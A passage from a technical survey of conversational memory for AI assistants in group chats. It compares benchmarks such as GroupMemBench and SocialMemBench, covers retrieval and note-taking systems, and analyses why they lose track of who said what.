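The possible drop on LongMemEval itself is also smaller for newer models. With the full history, Qwen3.5-27B answered 83.2% of the questions correctly in *ContextFact* (2026), and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.2% in *Chain-of-Memory* (2026). The filler therefore lowered their accuracy by at most 17 and 11 points, which would be the drop if they answered every question correctly from the evidence alone. Most of Qwen's errors were on questions that combine sessions or depend on dates. It correctly answered 94.3% of the questions about a single user remark and 75.2% of those that need several sessions.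 Not every model in use has improved this much. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four open models scored between 19.2% and 38.0% with the full history.

### Length, number and similarity

Hu and colleagues object that unrelated filler doesn't test whether a system can recognise the relevant message in dense, overlapping talk. In one of their examples, the system has to find the link to a colleague's final deliverable. The same person posted a different link for the same task two days earlier, so the system has to choose between the two however long the history is.

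In one study, accuracy fell from 54.5% on questions about one group chat to 19.7% on questions spanning three, even though the history was about a million tokens long in both cases. But questions that span three groups also usually require more pieces of evidence, so the fall may be due to harder reasoning rather than denser conversation.

The longer version of LongMemEval provides better support. *MemStrata* (2026) describes a retrieval system that answers the same 500 questions at both lengths and passes 24,000 tokens to the answer model each time, about 22% of the shorter history and 1.6% of the longer one. On questions that a single session can answer, the system got almost the same number right at both lengths (123 and 122), so thirteen times as much unrelated talk hardly affects a good search engine if all the evidence is in one place. Its losses were mostly on questions that combine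 sessions or depend on dates. Plain dense search also did well, answering 176 of 200 sampled questions from the longer version correctly.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In Chroma's conversation test, models did worse with the full history than with only the relevant parts, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. Together with UtilMem's results for unrelated sessions, these findings suggest that length still matters when a model reads the whole history unfiltered.

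Accuracy also depends on the number of distractors, though it doesn't always fall steadily as more are added. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of small models on general tasks with 1 to 50 distractors. On a maths task, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.5% to 44.0% over that range, while Qwen3-14B fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%. Three of the five models did slightly better with ten distractors than with one. Separate runs varied the distractors' similarity, and the effect depended on the task. More similar distractors cut accuracy on analogies from 52.3% to 21.0%, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a task labelled "context".

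Results from an actual memory test are just as uneven. *VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) tests models on how a user sounded in earlier conversations. The models read transcripts with written descriptions of the voice, such as "quick and light, laughs mid-sentence". The test places the evidence among 3, 5 or 10 unrelated sessions.

| Model | 3 sessions | 5 sessions | 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
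| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.4% | 56.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 30.2% | 27.2% |

Two of the three models improved when the number of distractor sessions rose from 3 to 5. Each figure comes from a single random selection and arrangement of the distractors, so Pahwa and colleagues are right not to infer a general trend. Their main experiment repeated the five-session condition with three selections, which gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance. GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points and Qwen3.5's 1.8, so their improvements of 3.4 and 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Opus's scores varied by only 0.7 points, so its fall of almost 7 points is more likely to be real. All of these histories are short. With five distractors they contain 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy on the benchmark's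 full histories, which contain about 100,000.

*MINTEval* (2026) suggests that distractors resembling the facts aren't always more harmful than unrelated ones. The researchers inserted one, three or five sentences between the facts in very simple stories. Some sentences came from novels and others had the same form as the facts. Accuracy generally fell as they added more. The two kinds lowered accuracy by similar amounts when a model read everything, but sentences from novels lowered it more with retrieval, which returned them more often. To keep the answers unchanged, the researchers had removed any inserted sentence with the same subject and object as a fact. This probably removed the most confusing similar sentences, so the result doesn't show that misleading talk is harmless.

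None of these experiments varied the distractors in a group conversation while keeping the question, evidence and length the same. In the dinner chat, such a test would replace the football complaint with an equally long message about Marta's allergies, then repeat the question about Leila's allergies.

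## What changes when several people talk: speaker, subject and asker

In a chat between one user and an assistant, the user who asks about a fact is usually also the person who supplied it and the person it concerns. In a group chat, these can be three different people. If Jonas mentions Leila's allergy and Marta later asks what Leila is allergic to, Jonas is the speaker, Leila is the subject, and Marta is the asker. GroupMemBench, a benchmark of workplace chats by Yang and colleagues, tests the asker's role most directly because it ties every question to a particular member of the group.

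### One question, two right answers

In Yang and colleagues' notation, when a user u_q asks a question q of a system with memory M, the answer is

a = f(q, u_q, M)

where f now stands for the answering step. LongMemEval's test items have no u_q, because only one person could be asking.

Suppose a member of the dinner chat asks the assistant, "Which day did I suggest for the dinner?" The right answer is Saturday 14 March if Marta is asking and Sunday 15 March if Owen is. The question and the history are the same, so a system that ignores u_q will give both of them the same reply, and at least one of them will get a wrong date. Leila and Jonas didn't suggest a day, so if either of them asks, the assistant should say so.

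Knowing who is asking isn't enough to tell which messages to search. In Marta's question, "I" refers to her as a speaker, so searching her own messages finds the answer. When Leila asks "What am I allergic to?", "I" refers to her as the subject, and searching her own messages would miss the answer because it is in a message from Jonas.

In *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) also define a query as a text plus the user who sends it. In their tests, the software adds the asker's identifier to the search terms. This helps a keyword search find messages labelled with the asker's name, which would help Marta but not Leila.

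### Choosing the author before the words

In GroupMemBench, software first decides who writes each message and what it responds to, and then a language model writes the text. The software works from a graph, in which labelled links join projects, the topics within each project, the phases of work within each topic, and the users. The links show who is active in which phase and which projects are related. Each phase lasts ten days and has an owner and a goal, such as moving a risk from "detected" to "mitigated".

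The graph covers four industries (technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing), each with 30,000 messages. The number of participants ranges from 6 in healthcare to 18 in technology. Each participant has a job, a level of expertise, a tone and a style, and no two have the same combination of tone and style.

The first step for each message is to pick its type. The settings call for 20% new posts, 60% replies and 20% cross-project messages, in which someone brings experience from one project to another. For a reply, the software picks a project, favouring those with few messages so far, and then a phase. Each phase has a weight

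w = 1 + 0.5 · min(n, 10) + 3 · n_unanswered + 2 · sin(πp)

where n is the number of messages in the phase, n_unanswered is the number of posts without a reply, and p is the phase's progress from 0 to 1. Take two phases that are both half finished. One has ten messages, including two unanswered posts, so its weight is 1 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 14. The other has two messages and no unanswered posts, so its weight is 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4. The next reply is therefore 3.5 times as likely to go to the first.

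The software then picks the message to answer, favouring recent ones, original posts and those that already have a few replies. It draws the reply's author from the people active in the phase, leaving out the person being answered and, where possible, the last three speakers. GPT-5 receives the author's persona and the phase's background and last 50 messages, then writes a reply of one to three sentences.

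The finished chats contain 27,222 posts (23%), 79,766 replies (66%) and 13,012 cross-project messages (11%). The cross-project share is about half the share specified in the settings. One likely reason is that the software rejects a link to another project if that project's phase began before the author's own.

Yang and colleagues also include some of the difficulties of real office conversation. About 5% of messages contain a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong detail or outdated information, which the model must state with full confidence. A quarter of replies must challenge something in the discussion. Of the 58,690 messages that the software tags as decisions, 352 are changes of decision. Because of the deliberate mistakes, a system can't find the current deadline just by taking the latest message that mentions one.

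Generated chats can still differ from real ones. *GroupChat-Bench*, which tests memory on realistic group chats, lists fragmented turns, pile-on reactions and interleaved topics as features that synthetic dialogue may lack. GroupMemBench interleaves topics because it runs many phases at once. But under its rule against reusing the last three speakers, a speaker rarely spreads one thought over several messages in a row, as people often do on a phone.

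### Six types of question

| Question type | Questions | What a right answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 182 | A link between distant messages, one of which refers to the other's subject only indirectly |
| Knowledge update | 107 | The current value of a changed decision, its earlier value, or the reason for the change |
| Temporal | 162 | Message dates and relative expressions such as "this Friday" |
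| Term ambiguity | 106 | A match between the asker's word for something and a colleague's different word |
| User-implicit | 49 | The identity of the "I" in the question and what the history contains about that person |
| Abstention | 109 or 139 | Recognition that the conversation doesn't contain the answer |

The two figures for abstention differ because the papers count different sets of questions. Guo and colleagues count 139 abstention questions out of 745 in total. The percentages that Yang and colleagues published fit 109 out of 715, and their results for each industry imply that the missing 30 all come from healthcare and manufacturing. Yang and colleagues describe the set they scored as "filtered", which may explain the difference. If the best system had handled the extra 30 as well as the other abstention questions, its overall score would have risen by about one point.

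Yang and colleagues trace one user-implicit question from the finance chats through every system they tested. A compliance officer, User_13, asks whom they need to get aligned on formatting rules in a certain phase. The answer is in an earlier message from User_13: "I need Finance and Data Engineering aligned on the same formatting rules". Other people had made similar requests in the same phase. For example, an IT lead, User_4, had called for a review by Finance, Data Engineering, quality assurance and the owners of the report templates.

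HippoRAG, which links stored passages through a graph, found the requests by User_4 and another compliance officer but missed User_13's. The judge marked the resulting answer, "Finance, Data Engineering, QA, and the report/template owners", wrong, though it would have been nearly perfect if User_4 had asked the question. A-Mem, a system of linked notes, returned three posts by a data analyst who had written a lot on the topic, and GPT-5 gave no answer. Mem0 had reduced several messages to the name of the phase, so GPT-5 guessed plausible but wrong departments.

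Three methods led to the right answer. BM25 ranked User_13's message second, and dense retrieval ranked it seventh out of ten, which was high enough for GPT-5 to use it. Hindsight, which rewrites messages into a structured store, kept User_13's name attached to the request and to the two departments. So a method can rewrite a message and still keep track of the speaker, though in this case rewriting often lost that information.

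Term ambiguity arises because people in different jobs use words differently. "Token" may mean a login credential to a security engineer, part of a word to someone who builds language models, and a digital asset to someone in finance. People may also use different words for the same work. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an engineer writes "PPO", the name of a method for training models, where a manager writes "alignment". If the engineer wrote only that the PPO run ends on Thursday, and the manager asks when the alignment work will finish, a keyword search has little to match. The system needs information about which project the two people share and what each of them calls it.

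### How the systems scored

Yang and colleagues tested three retrieval methods and five memory systems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes and built the graphs for the systems that use a language model for those tasks. GPT-5 wrote and graded all the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions of each type in the headings.

| Method | Multi-hop (182) | Update (107) | Ambiguity (106) | Implicit (49) | Temporal (162) | Abstention (109) | All (715) |
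|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Dense retrieval | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| GraphRAG | 12.1 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |
| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| MemGPT | 22.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
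| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |

Hindsight did best, with 329 right answers out of 715. BM25 had 309, ahead of the other four memory systems. The benchmark's filter for hard questions probably lowers all these scores.

Knowledge update was the hardest type, with a best score of 27.1%. No method scored above 37.7% on term ambiguity, and BM25 did worse there than on any other type, as expected when the question and the evidence use different words. BM25 and Hindsight tied for the best result on temporal questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend less on group structure because a date points directly to the answer.

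High abstention scores inflate the overall results. A program that refused every question would get all 109 abstention questions right and score 15.2% overall. Mem0 had the best abstention score, but it answered only 15.5% of the other 606 questions correctly, compared with 40.4% for Hindsight and 37.0% for BM25. Yang and colleagues attribute its refusals to how little it stores rather than to an ability to recognise when it lacks the answer. A system that has lost most of the conversation will often be correct when it reports that it can't find something.

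The 49 user-implicit questions are too few to rank the eight methods. A score of 46.9% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and five of the methods got between 20 and 23 questions right, a range of about six points. The questions are also unevenly spread, with 28 from technology and two from healthcare.

### The ranking in later tests

Three later papers ran some of the same methods on the full set of 745 questions. *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker answer model than GPT-5. Zheng et al. and Guo et al. each used two newer models. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, and a dash means the paper didn't test that method.

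| Tests by | Answer model | BM25 | Dense retrieval | A-Mem | HippoRAG | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 35.1 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 37.7 | 33.3 | – | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6 | 34.5 | 27.1 | 27.0 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6-luna | 46.2 | 35.3 | 26.6 | 27.1 | – |
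| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 42.8 | 54.5 | 51.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7 | 47.5 | 41.3 | 54.6 | 50.9 |

Hindsight beat BM25 every time, but never by more than 2.8 points, and by only one question in the last row. BM25's lead over the other memory systems is less consistent. In the GPT-5.5 tests, four of the five memory systems beat it, the reverse of the original result. HippoRAG improved most, though Zhuang, Guo and their colleagues used its second version.

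The differences within a column are too large for the answer model alone to explain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering in both tests, A-Mem got 11 of the 49 user-implicit questions right for Zheng and colleagues and 34 for Guo and colleagues. Zheng's team fed A-Mem five messages at a time to save money, which may have mixed several people's statements in one note. The two teams also used different judges. Whatever the cause, anyone who claims that a particular memory system can't tell people apart needs to say how the testers set it up.

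Some systems do only about as well as a program that refuses every question, which would score 18.7% on the full set. Zhuang and colleagues measured 17.1% for LightMem, a memory system designed for low cost, and 19.1% for GraphRAG.

Guo and colleagues' T-Mem has the highest score in these papers, 63.1%. It leaves the messages as they are, uses BM25 to find promising ones, and then looks for more evidence in the discussion within about half a day of them. The best scores on the two hardest types have also risen since the original results, to 44.9% on knowledge update, by T-Mem, and 59.4% on term ambiguity, by another memory system, MemGAS.

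### Two explanations for the low scores

Yang and colleagues trace the failures to two features that memory systems have carried over from single-user assistants. The systems use a person's identity only to store that person's data separately, not to interpret what people say. They also overwrite one statement with another when the two conflict. That is often right for one user, whose new address replaces the old one, but in a group the conflict may be a disagreement. If Jonas finds the Thai restaurant expensive and Marta finds it cheap, a system with a single entry for its prices will lose one of their opinions.

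*One Assistant, Many Memories*, the paper that introduced GroupAssistBench, reviews earlier results, including GroupMemBench's, and lists mixing up speakers and overwriting statements among the typical failures in groups. The review adds no new measurements.

The first explanation is partly a claim about how the software works, which one can check by reading its code. The accuracy table can show only whether the results fit the explanation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best memory system's extra processing contributed nothing on user-implicit questions, because it only tied with dense retrieval, but 49 questions are too few to support that conclusion. Hindsight, which kept the speaker's name in the example above, scored no higher than BM25 on these questions, so the scores don't clearly show that keeping names helps either.

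BM25 also had information about who wrote each message, even though it is a keyword search. In the example, each indexed message begins with its author, the author's job, the phase and the time. The question includes the phase's name, so the search can match the label as well as the message. When Guo and colleagues left such labels out of T-Mem's first search, its accuracy fell by about two points. A fair reading of Yang and colleagues' comparison is therefore that labelled original messages did better than most of the notes, not that a method that ignores identity beat methods that use it.

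Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing the first explanation. SpeakerMem-R1 records the source and the subject of each statement separately. When they removed its notes about individual people, its accuracy on GroupMemBench fell from 47.9% to 41.1%, slightly below the 42.0% it scored with only the original messages. Notes organised by person therefore seem to be useful. However, the experiment removed the content of those notes along with the names, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing who said what. With GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 42.7%, lower than BM25.

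The second explanation fits the table less well. BM25 searches the original messages, so every version of a decision is still there to find, yet it answered only 27 of the 107 knowledge-update questions correctly. HippoRAG, the best method on this type, answered 29. Overwriting may do harm in other systems, but it can't explain BM25's failures.

Mem0 had the worst result, with 5 of the 107 right, and Yang and colleagues explain that it added new statements next to obsolete ones without reconciling them. This is the opposite fault, a failure to replace old information. The two faults should produce different errors. A system that overwrites should be able to give the current deadline but not the previous one, while a system that only adds should have both and may pick the wrong one. The update category includes questions about both values, but the table combines them in one score.

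Results also depend on what happens after the search. In Guo and colleagues' tests, BM25 supplied the same messages to both answer models, but GPT-5.5 got 22 of the update questions right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 43. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because each model graded its own answers. Overwriting can't explain any of the gap, because the stored messages were identical.

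## What is lost when conversation becomes stored notes

When a memory system answers only from its notes, it can't recover anything they leave out. Two different conversations, H₁ and H₂, may produce the same notes, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂), where C is the function introduced earlier that turns a history into a store. The search and the answer model then have the same material, even if the right answers differ. For example, in a second version of the dinner chat, Jonas might have the peanut allergy instead of Leila. If the note in both versions is "peanut allergy, warn the restaurant", even a perfect answer model can only guess who has it.

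### Turning the dinner chat into notes

Ingestion begins with extraction, where a language model picks out what seems worth keeping. From Jonas's message about the kitchen, it might write "Leila is allergic to peanuts" or only "The group should warn the restaurant". The second note sounds reasonable but omits the allergy.

The system must then assign each note to a person. If it files each statement under the speaker, it attributes the peanut allergy to Jonas, and the milk restriction to Leila instead of her son.

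Next, the system merges new notes with old ones. When Owen moves the booking, the system might replace "Dinner is on Saturday 14 March" with "The group agreed on Sunday 15 March". The new date is right, but the note no longer includes the old date or Owen's reason for changing it. Leila asked about a babysitter the day before the change, so she may well have booked one for Saturday. An assistant that has only the new date can't warn her. "The group agreed" is also an overstatement, because Owen and Marta have accepted Sunday but Jonas and Leila haven't replied.

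Finally, some systems stop using the original messages. The software can then no longer check a doubtful note against what Jonas wrote, so the mistake is permanent.

In an early version of Owolabi's tests, Mem0 received one message at a time and stored notes such as "User likes X", without the person's name. Giving it whole sessions fixed this. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2024, it usually recorded facts promptly but often altered them later while compressing its notes.

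### Notes against the original messages

Owolabi measured the effect with SocialMemBench, which has 1,031 questions about 43 synthetic groups of 4 to 30 members. Four memory systems processed each group's sessions in order: Mem0; LangMem, which periodically consolidates its notes; Graphiti, which builds a dated graph of people and their relationships; and Cognee, which combines a graph with dense search. GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes for all four and answered the questions, normally from the top ten search results.

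The same model also answered from the full conversation and from ten original messages found by dense retrieval. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the number of questions in the headings. It leaves out three categories, but the overall scores include them. Subject-Mem and SMG are experimental systems that Owolabi built to test possible fixes.

| Method | All (1,031) | Attribution (80) | Group decision (81) | Norm exception (54) | Theory of mind (92) | Changed preference (262) | Departed member (10) |
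|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.370 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Original messages | 0.346 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Graphiti | 0.178 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LangMem | 0.162 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Mem0 | 0.143 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Cognee | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
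| Subject-Mem | 0.321 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| SMG | 0.214 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18, at most about half the score for searching the original messages. Ten messages gave almost the same overall score as the whole conversation, which averages 171 messages. The memory systems did much better on group decisions than on most other questions, partly because the decision questions are multiple choice and a guess can be right. Attribution and norm questions are also multiple choice.

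Owolabi then varied three parts of the set-up on a subset of 15 groups with 174 questions:

- Replacing the answer model with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't raise any of the four systems above 0.262. Searching the original messages scored at least 0.347 with every answer model.
- Increasing the number of search results from three to ten raised the score for original messages from 0.254 to 0.362, while none of the four systems gained more than 0.045. With only three results, LangMem was fairly close, at 0.218.
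- Having GPT-4o write Graphiti's notes lowered its score from 0.235 to 0.199. Attribution improved, but only by two questions out of 19.

These results fit the explanation that the notes lack the necessary information, since a better answer model or a wider search cannot recover details the system never stored. The evidence about the extraction model is more limited because it comes from one system.

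Owolabi chose a weak answer model because a strong reasoning model might work around missing or misfiled facts and hide the fault. The low scores are therefore useful for comparing ways of storing a conversation, but they don't indicate how well a current assistant would do. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the benchmark, using newer models to build the memory and answer the questions. The table compares average scores on the same 0 to 1 scale, and a dash means Owolabi didn't test the method.

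| Method | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.370 | 0.592 | 0.769 |
| Dense retrieval of original messages | 0.346 | 0.300 | 0.519 |
| Mem0 | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.252 |
| A-Mem | – | 0.608 | 0.607 |
| HippoRAG | – | 0.584 | 0.726 |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | – | 0.710 | 0.731 |

Mem0 still did badly, but A-Mem and HippoRAG beat dense retrieval with both models. The earlier result therefore applies to four particular systems, not to memory systems in general. HippoRAG also keeps the original passages, so it avoids the most damaging step. The comparison may favour A-Mem and HippoRAG somewhat, because they processed five messages at a time while dense retrieval returned single messages. With groups of five, a match on one message could also bring in its neighbours, which would help in conversations where one person answers another's question in three words.

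### Five explanations and two repairs

Owolabi traces the losses to five design faults and tests repairs for two of them.

One fault is putting everyone's statements in a single store without recording whom they are about. Subject-Mem addresses this by using GPT-4o-mini to turn each message into subject-fact pairs. Jonas's message would become "[About: Leila] allergic to peanuts". Subject-Mem scored 0.78 on attribution, compared with 0.25 to 0.46 for the four existing systems.

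Owolabi credits the filing method, but Subject-Mem also differs from those systems in that it processes every message separately, keeps the speaker's name with each note, and never merges notes. Isolating the effect of filing would require rerunning Subject-Mem with each fact filed under its speaker and everything else unchanged. The original messages scored slightly higher still, at 0.82, because each one includes its author's name and most attribution questions are about who expressed a view.

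Processing each message separately also removes context that some messages need. In the earlier example about Priya's switch to volleyball, "i did. moved on." is unclear without Devon's question about half-marathons. Subject-Mem's instructions also limit it to facts that are clearly about a named person. Leila's son is unnamed, so Subject-Mem would probably either drop his milk restriction or file it under Leila.

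Another fault is to treat a group's decision as what every member wanted. Social Memory Graph (SMG) can record that a member rejects a group norm by linking the two. It scored 0.70 on questions about group decisions, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for existing systems. SMG answered about seven more of the 81 questions correctly than Graphiti, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the improvement could be due to chance. On exceptions to group norms, where recording dissent should help most, SMG beat LangMem by only about one question. SMG also uses the question's category to choose which links to follow, and an ordinary assistant would first have to work out that category.

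The existing systems also had no way to record what one member knows about another. "Theory of mind" questions test this, and might ask what Marta's choice of restaurant reveals about her knowledge of Leila's allergy. SMG has a special link for such knowledge, but the link is little use if the extraction step rarely fills it. SMG scored only 0.11 on these questions, while Subject-Mem scored 0.24 without such a link.

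A fourth fault is keeping only the latest version of a preference. An answer about a changed preference earns a third of a point each for the old preference, the new one and the cause of the change, so a system that stores only the new one can earn at most a third of the marks. SMG links each new preference to the old one, but it scored 0.10.

The weak answer model contributes to the low scores on both question types. Even with the whole conversation, GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.31 on theory of mind and 0.28 on changed preferences. In later tests by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full conversation correctly answered 77.2% of the theory of mind questions and 68.3% of those on changed preferences. With Mem0's notes, it correctly answered 3.3% and 12.2%. These percentages count only answers judged right overall, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages, but they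 show that a newer model can answer most of these questions if it has the conversation.

The last fault is merging different people into one entry. Owolabi suggests that Graphiti does this in large groups, and that later sessions then overwrite its notes on members who have left. The main evidence is its score of 0.00 on departed members, but there are only ten such questions, from four groups in the smallest size class (4 to 6 members), so they can't show what happens in groups of 15 or more. Graphiti's overall score was also slightly higher in large groups (0.170) than in medium-sized ones (0.160). Graphiti clearly failed on the questions about departed members, but the reason is uncertain.

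### When notes help

Replacing messages with extracted facts may not itself cause the loss. Subject-Mem also does this, and its overall score of 0.321 was close to the 0.346 for the original messages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash answering the smaller set of questions, Subject-Mem scored slightly higher than the original messages, 0.364 to 0.347, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues stored the conversations from the 1.5-million-token version of LongMemEval as whole sessions, single rounds (one user message and the assistant's reply), summaries, or extracted facts about the user. With GPT-4o answering, rounds worked better than whole sessions. Replacing either with summaries or facts generally lowered accuracy, but facts consistently helped on questions that combine several sessions.

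Wu and colleagues suggest that facts help there because extraction puts the same kind of information into the same simple form. In the earlier example of spending on a dog, "Vet bill, $90" and "Leash, $35" are easier to find and add up than two long conversations that mention those amounts in passing. But the extracted facts may omit details needed to answer other questions about those conversations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, extracted the facts, so a better extractor might lose less.

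They also got some of the benefit without the loss by storing the original rounds and adding the extracted facts to the text that the search matches. When someone asks about the dog, the fact helps the search find the right round, and the answer model then reads the original wording.

| Text used for the search | Evidence found in top 5 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 5 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
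| Original round | 58.2% | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| Extracted facts only | 53.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Original round and facts | 64.4% | 65.7% | 72.0% |

The answer model received the original rounds in every row, so the differences come from the search alone. Indexing by facts alone worked slightly worse than indexing by the original text, but adding facts to the original text improved the index.

### Keeping the messages and training the note-taker

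SpeakerMem-R1, from Zheng and colleagues, uses both messages and notes when it answers. Ordinary software first saves every message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel. A language model called the Writer then reads a stretch of conversation and the current notes, and adds a note, updates one or does nothing.

For the dinner chat, the Writer should add a note with Leila as the owner, Jonas as the source and a link to his message. It should file the change of date under the group, with Owen as the source, because a decision belongs to the group even if one person announces it. When the date changes, the software keeps the Saturday note, adds the Sunday note and links the two, so questions about the current date can be answered from the newest note and questions about the change from both.

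To find out what each kind of memory contributes, Zheng and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Benchmark | Messages and notes | Messages only | Notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialMemBench | 69.2% | 54.8% | 42.6% |
| EverMemBench | 61.9% | 48.9% | 38.3% |
| GroupMemBench | 47.9% | 42.0% | 33.2% |

On all three group benchmarks, notes alone did worst and notes combined with messages did best. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of combining them, because removing one kind of memory also gives the answer model less to read. The first column also uses the better of two configurations for each benchmark. Neither point explains why notes alone did so much worse than messages alone, a gap one would expect if the notes had lost important details.

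Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to be the Writer. They first trained it to imitate example notes, most of them written by the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model then wrote eight versions of the notes for each conversation, and training favoured the choices that earned higher rewards.

Part of the reward depends on how closely the notes match a reference set. If F_p is the match for person p, from 0 to 1, the matching score is

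Φ = 0.8 · (average of F_p) + 0.2 · (lowest F_p)

The group as a whole counts as one of the "people". The second term lowers Φ when the notes cover talkative members well but miss details about a quiet one. For example, if four people have matches of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 but Φ is 0.58. If all four have 0.7, Φ is 0.70.

Another part of the reward comes from answering questions:

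R = accuracy with messages and notes − accuracy with messages only

The Writer therefore gets no credit for questions that the original messages already answer. It also loses reward for invalid or repeated entries.

The test used 305 questions about ten SocialMemBench groups that were not in the training data. With the imitation-trained Writer, the system answered 57.4% correctly, and further training raised this to 68.2%, a gain of 33 correct answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the Writer, it answered 71.5% correctly. Each figure is an average of three runs, which differed by at most four questions.

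The search and answer steps stayed the same, so the gain of almost 11 points comes from better notes. This shows that note-taking matters more cleanly than the comparison between Subject-Mem and the existing systems does. Graphiti, by contrast, didn't improve when a stronger model wrote its notes. One possible reason is that SpeakerMem-R1 has separate places for the source, the owner and earlier versions, so a better Writer can record these details. But 10 of the 15 training conversations came from SocialMemBench too, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that the gain would carry over to other kinds of conversation.

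### What the extra processing buys

Yang and colleagues recorded the cost of building each system's memory on GroupMemBench. The costs below are averages per industry (30,000 messages) and exclude answering questions.

| Method | Ingestion cost | Storage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | About $0 | Not reported | 43.2% |
| MemGPT | $0.43 | 0.69 GB | 28.2% |
| HippoRAG | $8.64 | 5.76 GB | 39.7% |
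| GraphRAG | $12.51 | 3.00 GB | 20.6% |
| Mem0 | $18.41 | 0.99 GB | 25.7% |
| A-Mem | $26.13 | 6.60 GB | 35.1% |
| Hindsight | $32.10 | 4.25 GB | 46.0% |

Individual costs ranged from $0.31 for MemGPT on the manufacturing chats to $51.04 for Hindsight on the finance chats. MemGPT was cheap because it only indexed the text and didn't have a language model rewrite it.

Hindsight, the only system to beat BM25 overall, answered 20 more questions correctly and cost about $128 across the four industries. The return varied widely by industry. In finance, Hindsight scored 51.9% against BM25's 42.1%, but HippoRAG reached 49.1% for $10.01, a fifth of Hindsight's price. In technology, Hindsight scored 41.8% and cost $21.81, while BM25 scored 46.0% for almost nothing.

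Yang and colleagues conclude that the processing isn't worth its cost on average, which is fair for the systems they tested. The price matters less than the notes' failure to reliably improve answers. Even Hindsight's notes cost only about a tenth of a cent per message, which a company might gladly pay for reliably better answers.

SpeakerMem-R1 also uses far more tokens than a simple search. Zheng and colleagues report that it used 40.6 million tokens on the three group benchmarks, including those for answering. Dense retrieval used 5.2 million, and Mem0, A-Mem and HippoRAG each used between 62 and 73 million. Some of these counts appear to be estimates, since dense retrieval has exactly the same number of tokens per question on every benchmark. Batch size accounts for much of the difference between SpeakerMem-R1 and the other memory systems. Its Writer processed 25 messages or a whole session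 per call, while the others processed five messages at a time because larger batches can make their notes worse.

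## Whether the right message is found, and whether finding it is enough

Whether a system stores original messages or notes, it has to find the right ones when asked a question, and the answer model then has to use them correctly. A wrong answer can look the same whether the search missed the evidence or the model misread it, but better search can fix only the first problem and a better model only the second.

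### Separating search from reading

Researchers usually measure search by recall@k, the share of the evidence that appears among the top k results. If E is the set of evidence items for a question and R_k is the set of top k results, then

recall@k = |E ∩ R_k| / |E|

Owen's question in the dinner chat depends on two messages, Jonas's about peanuts and his own about Sunday. If the top three results include only Jonas's message, recall@3 is 0.5. A stricter measure counts a search as successful only if it finds all the evidence, so this search would fail.

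With the strict rule, accuracy splits into two parts:

P(correct) = P(found) · P(correct | found) + P(not found) · P(correct | not found)

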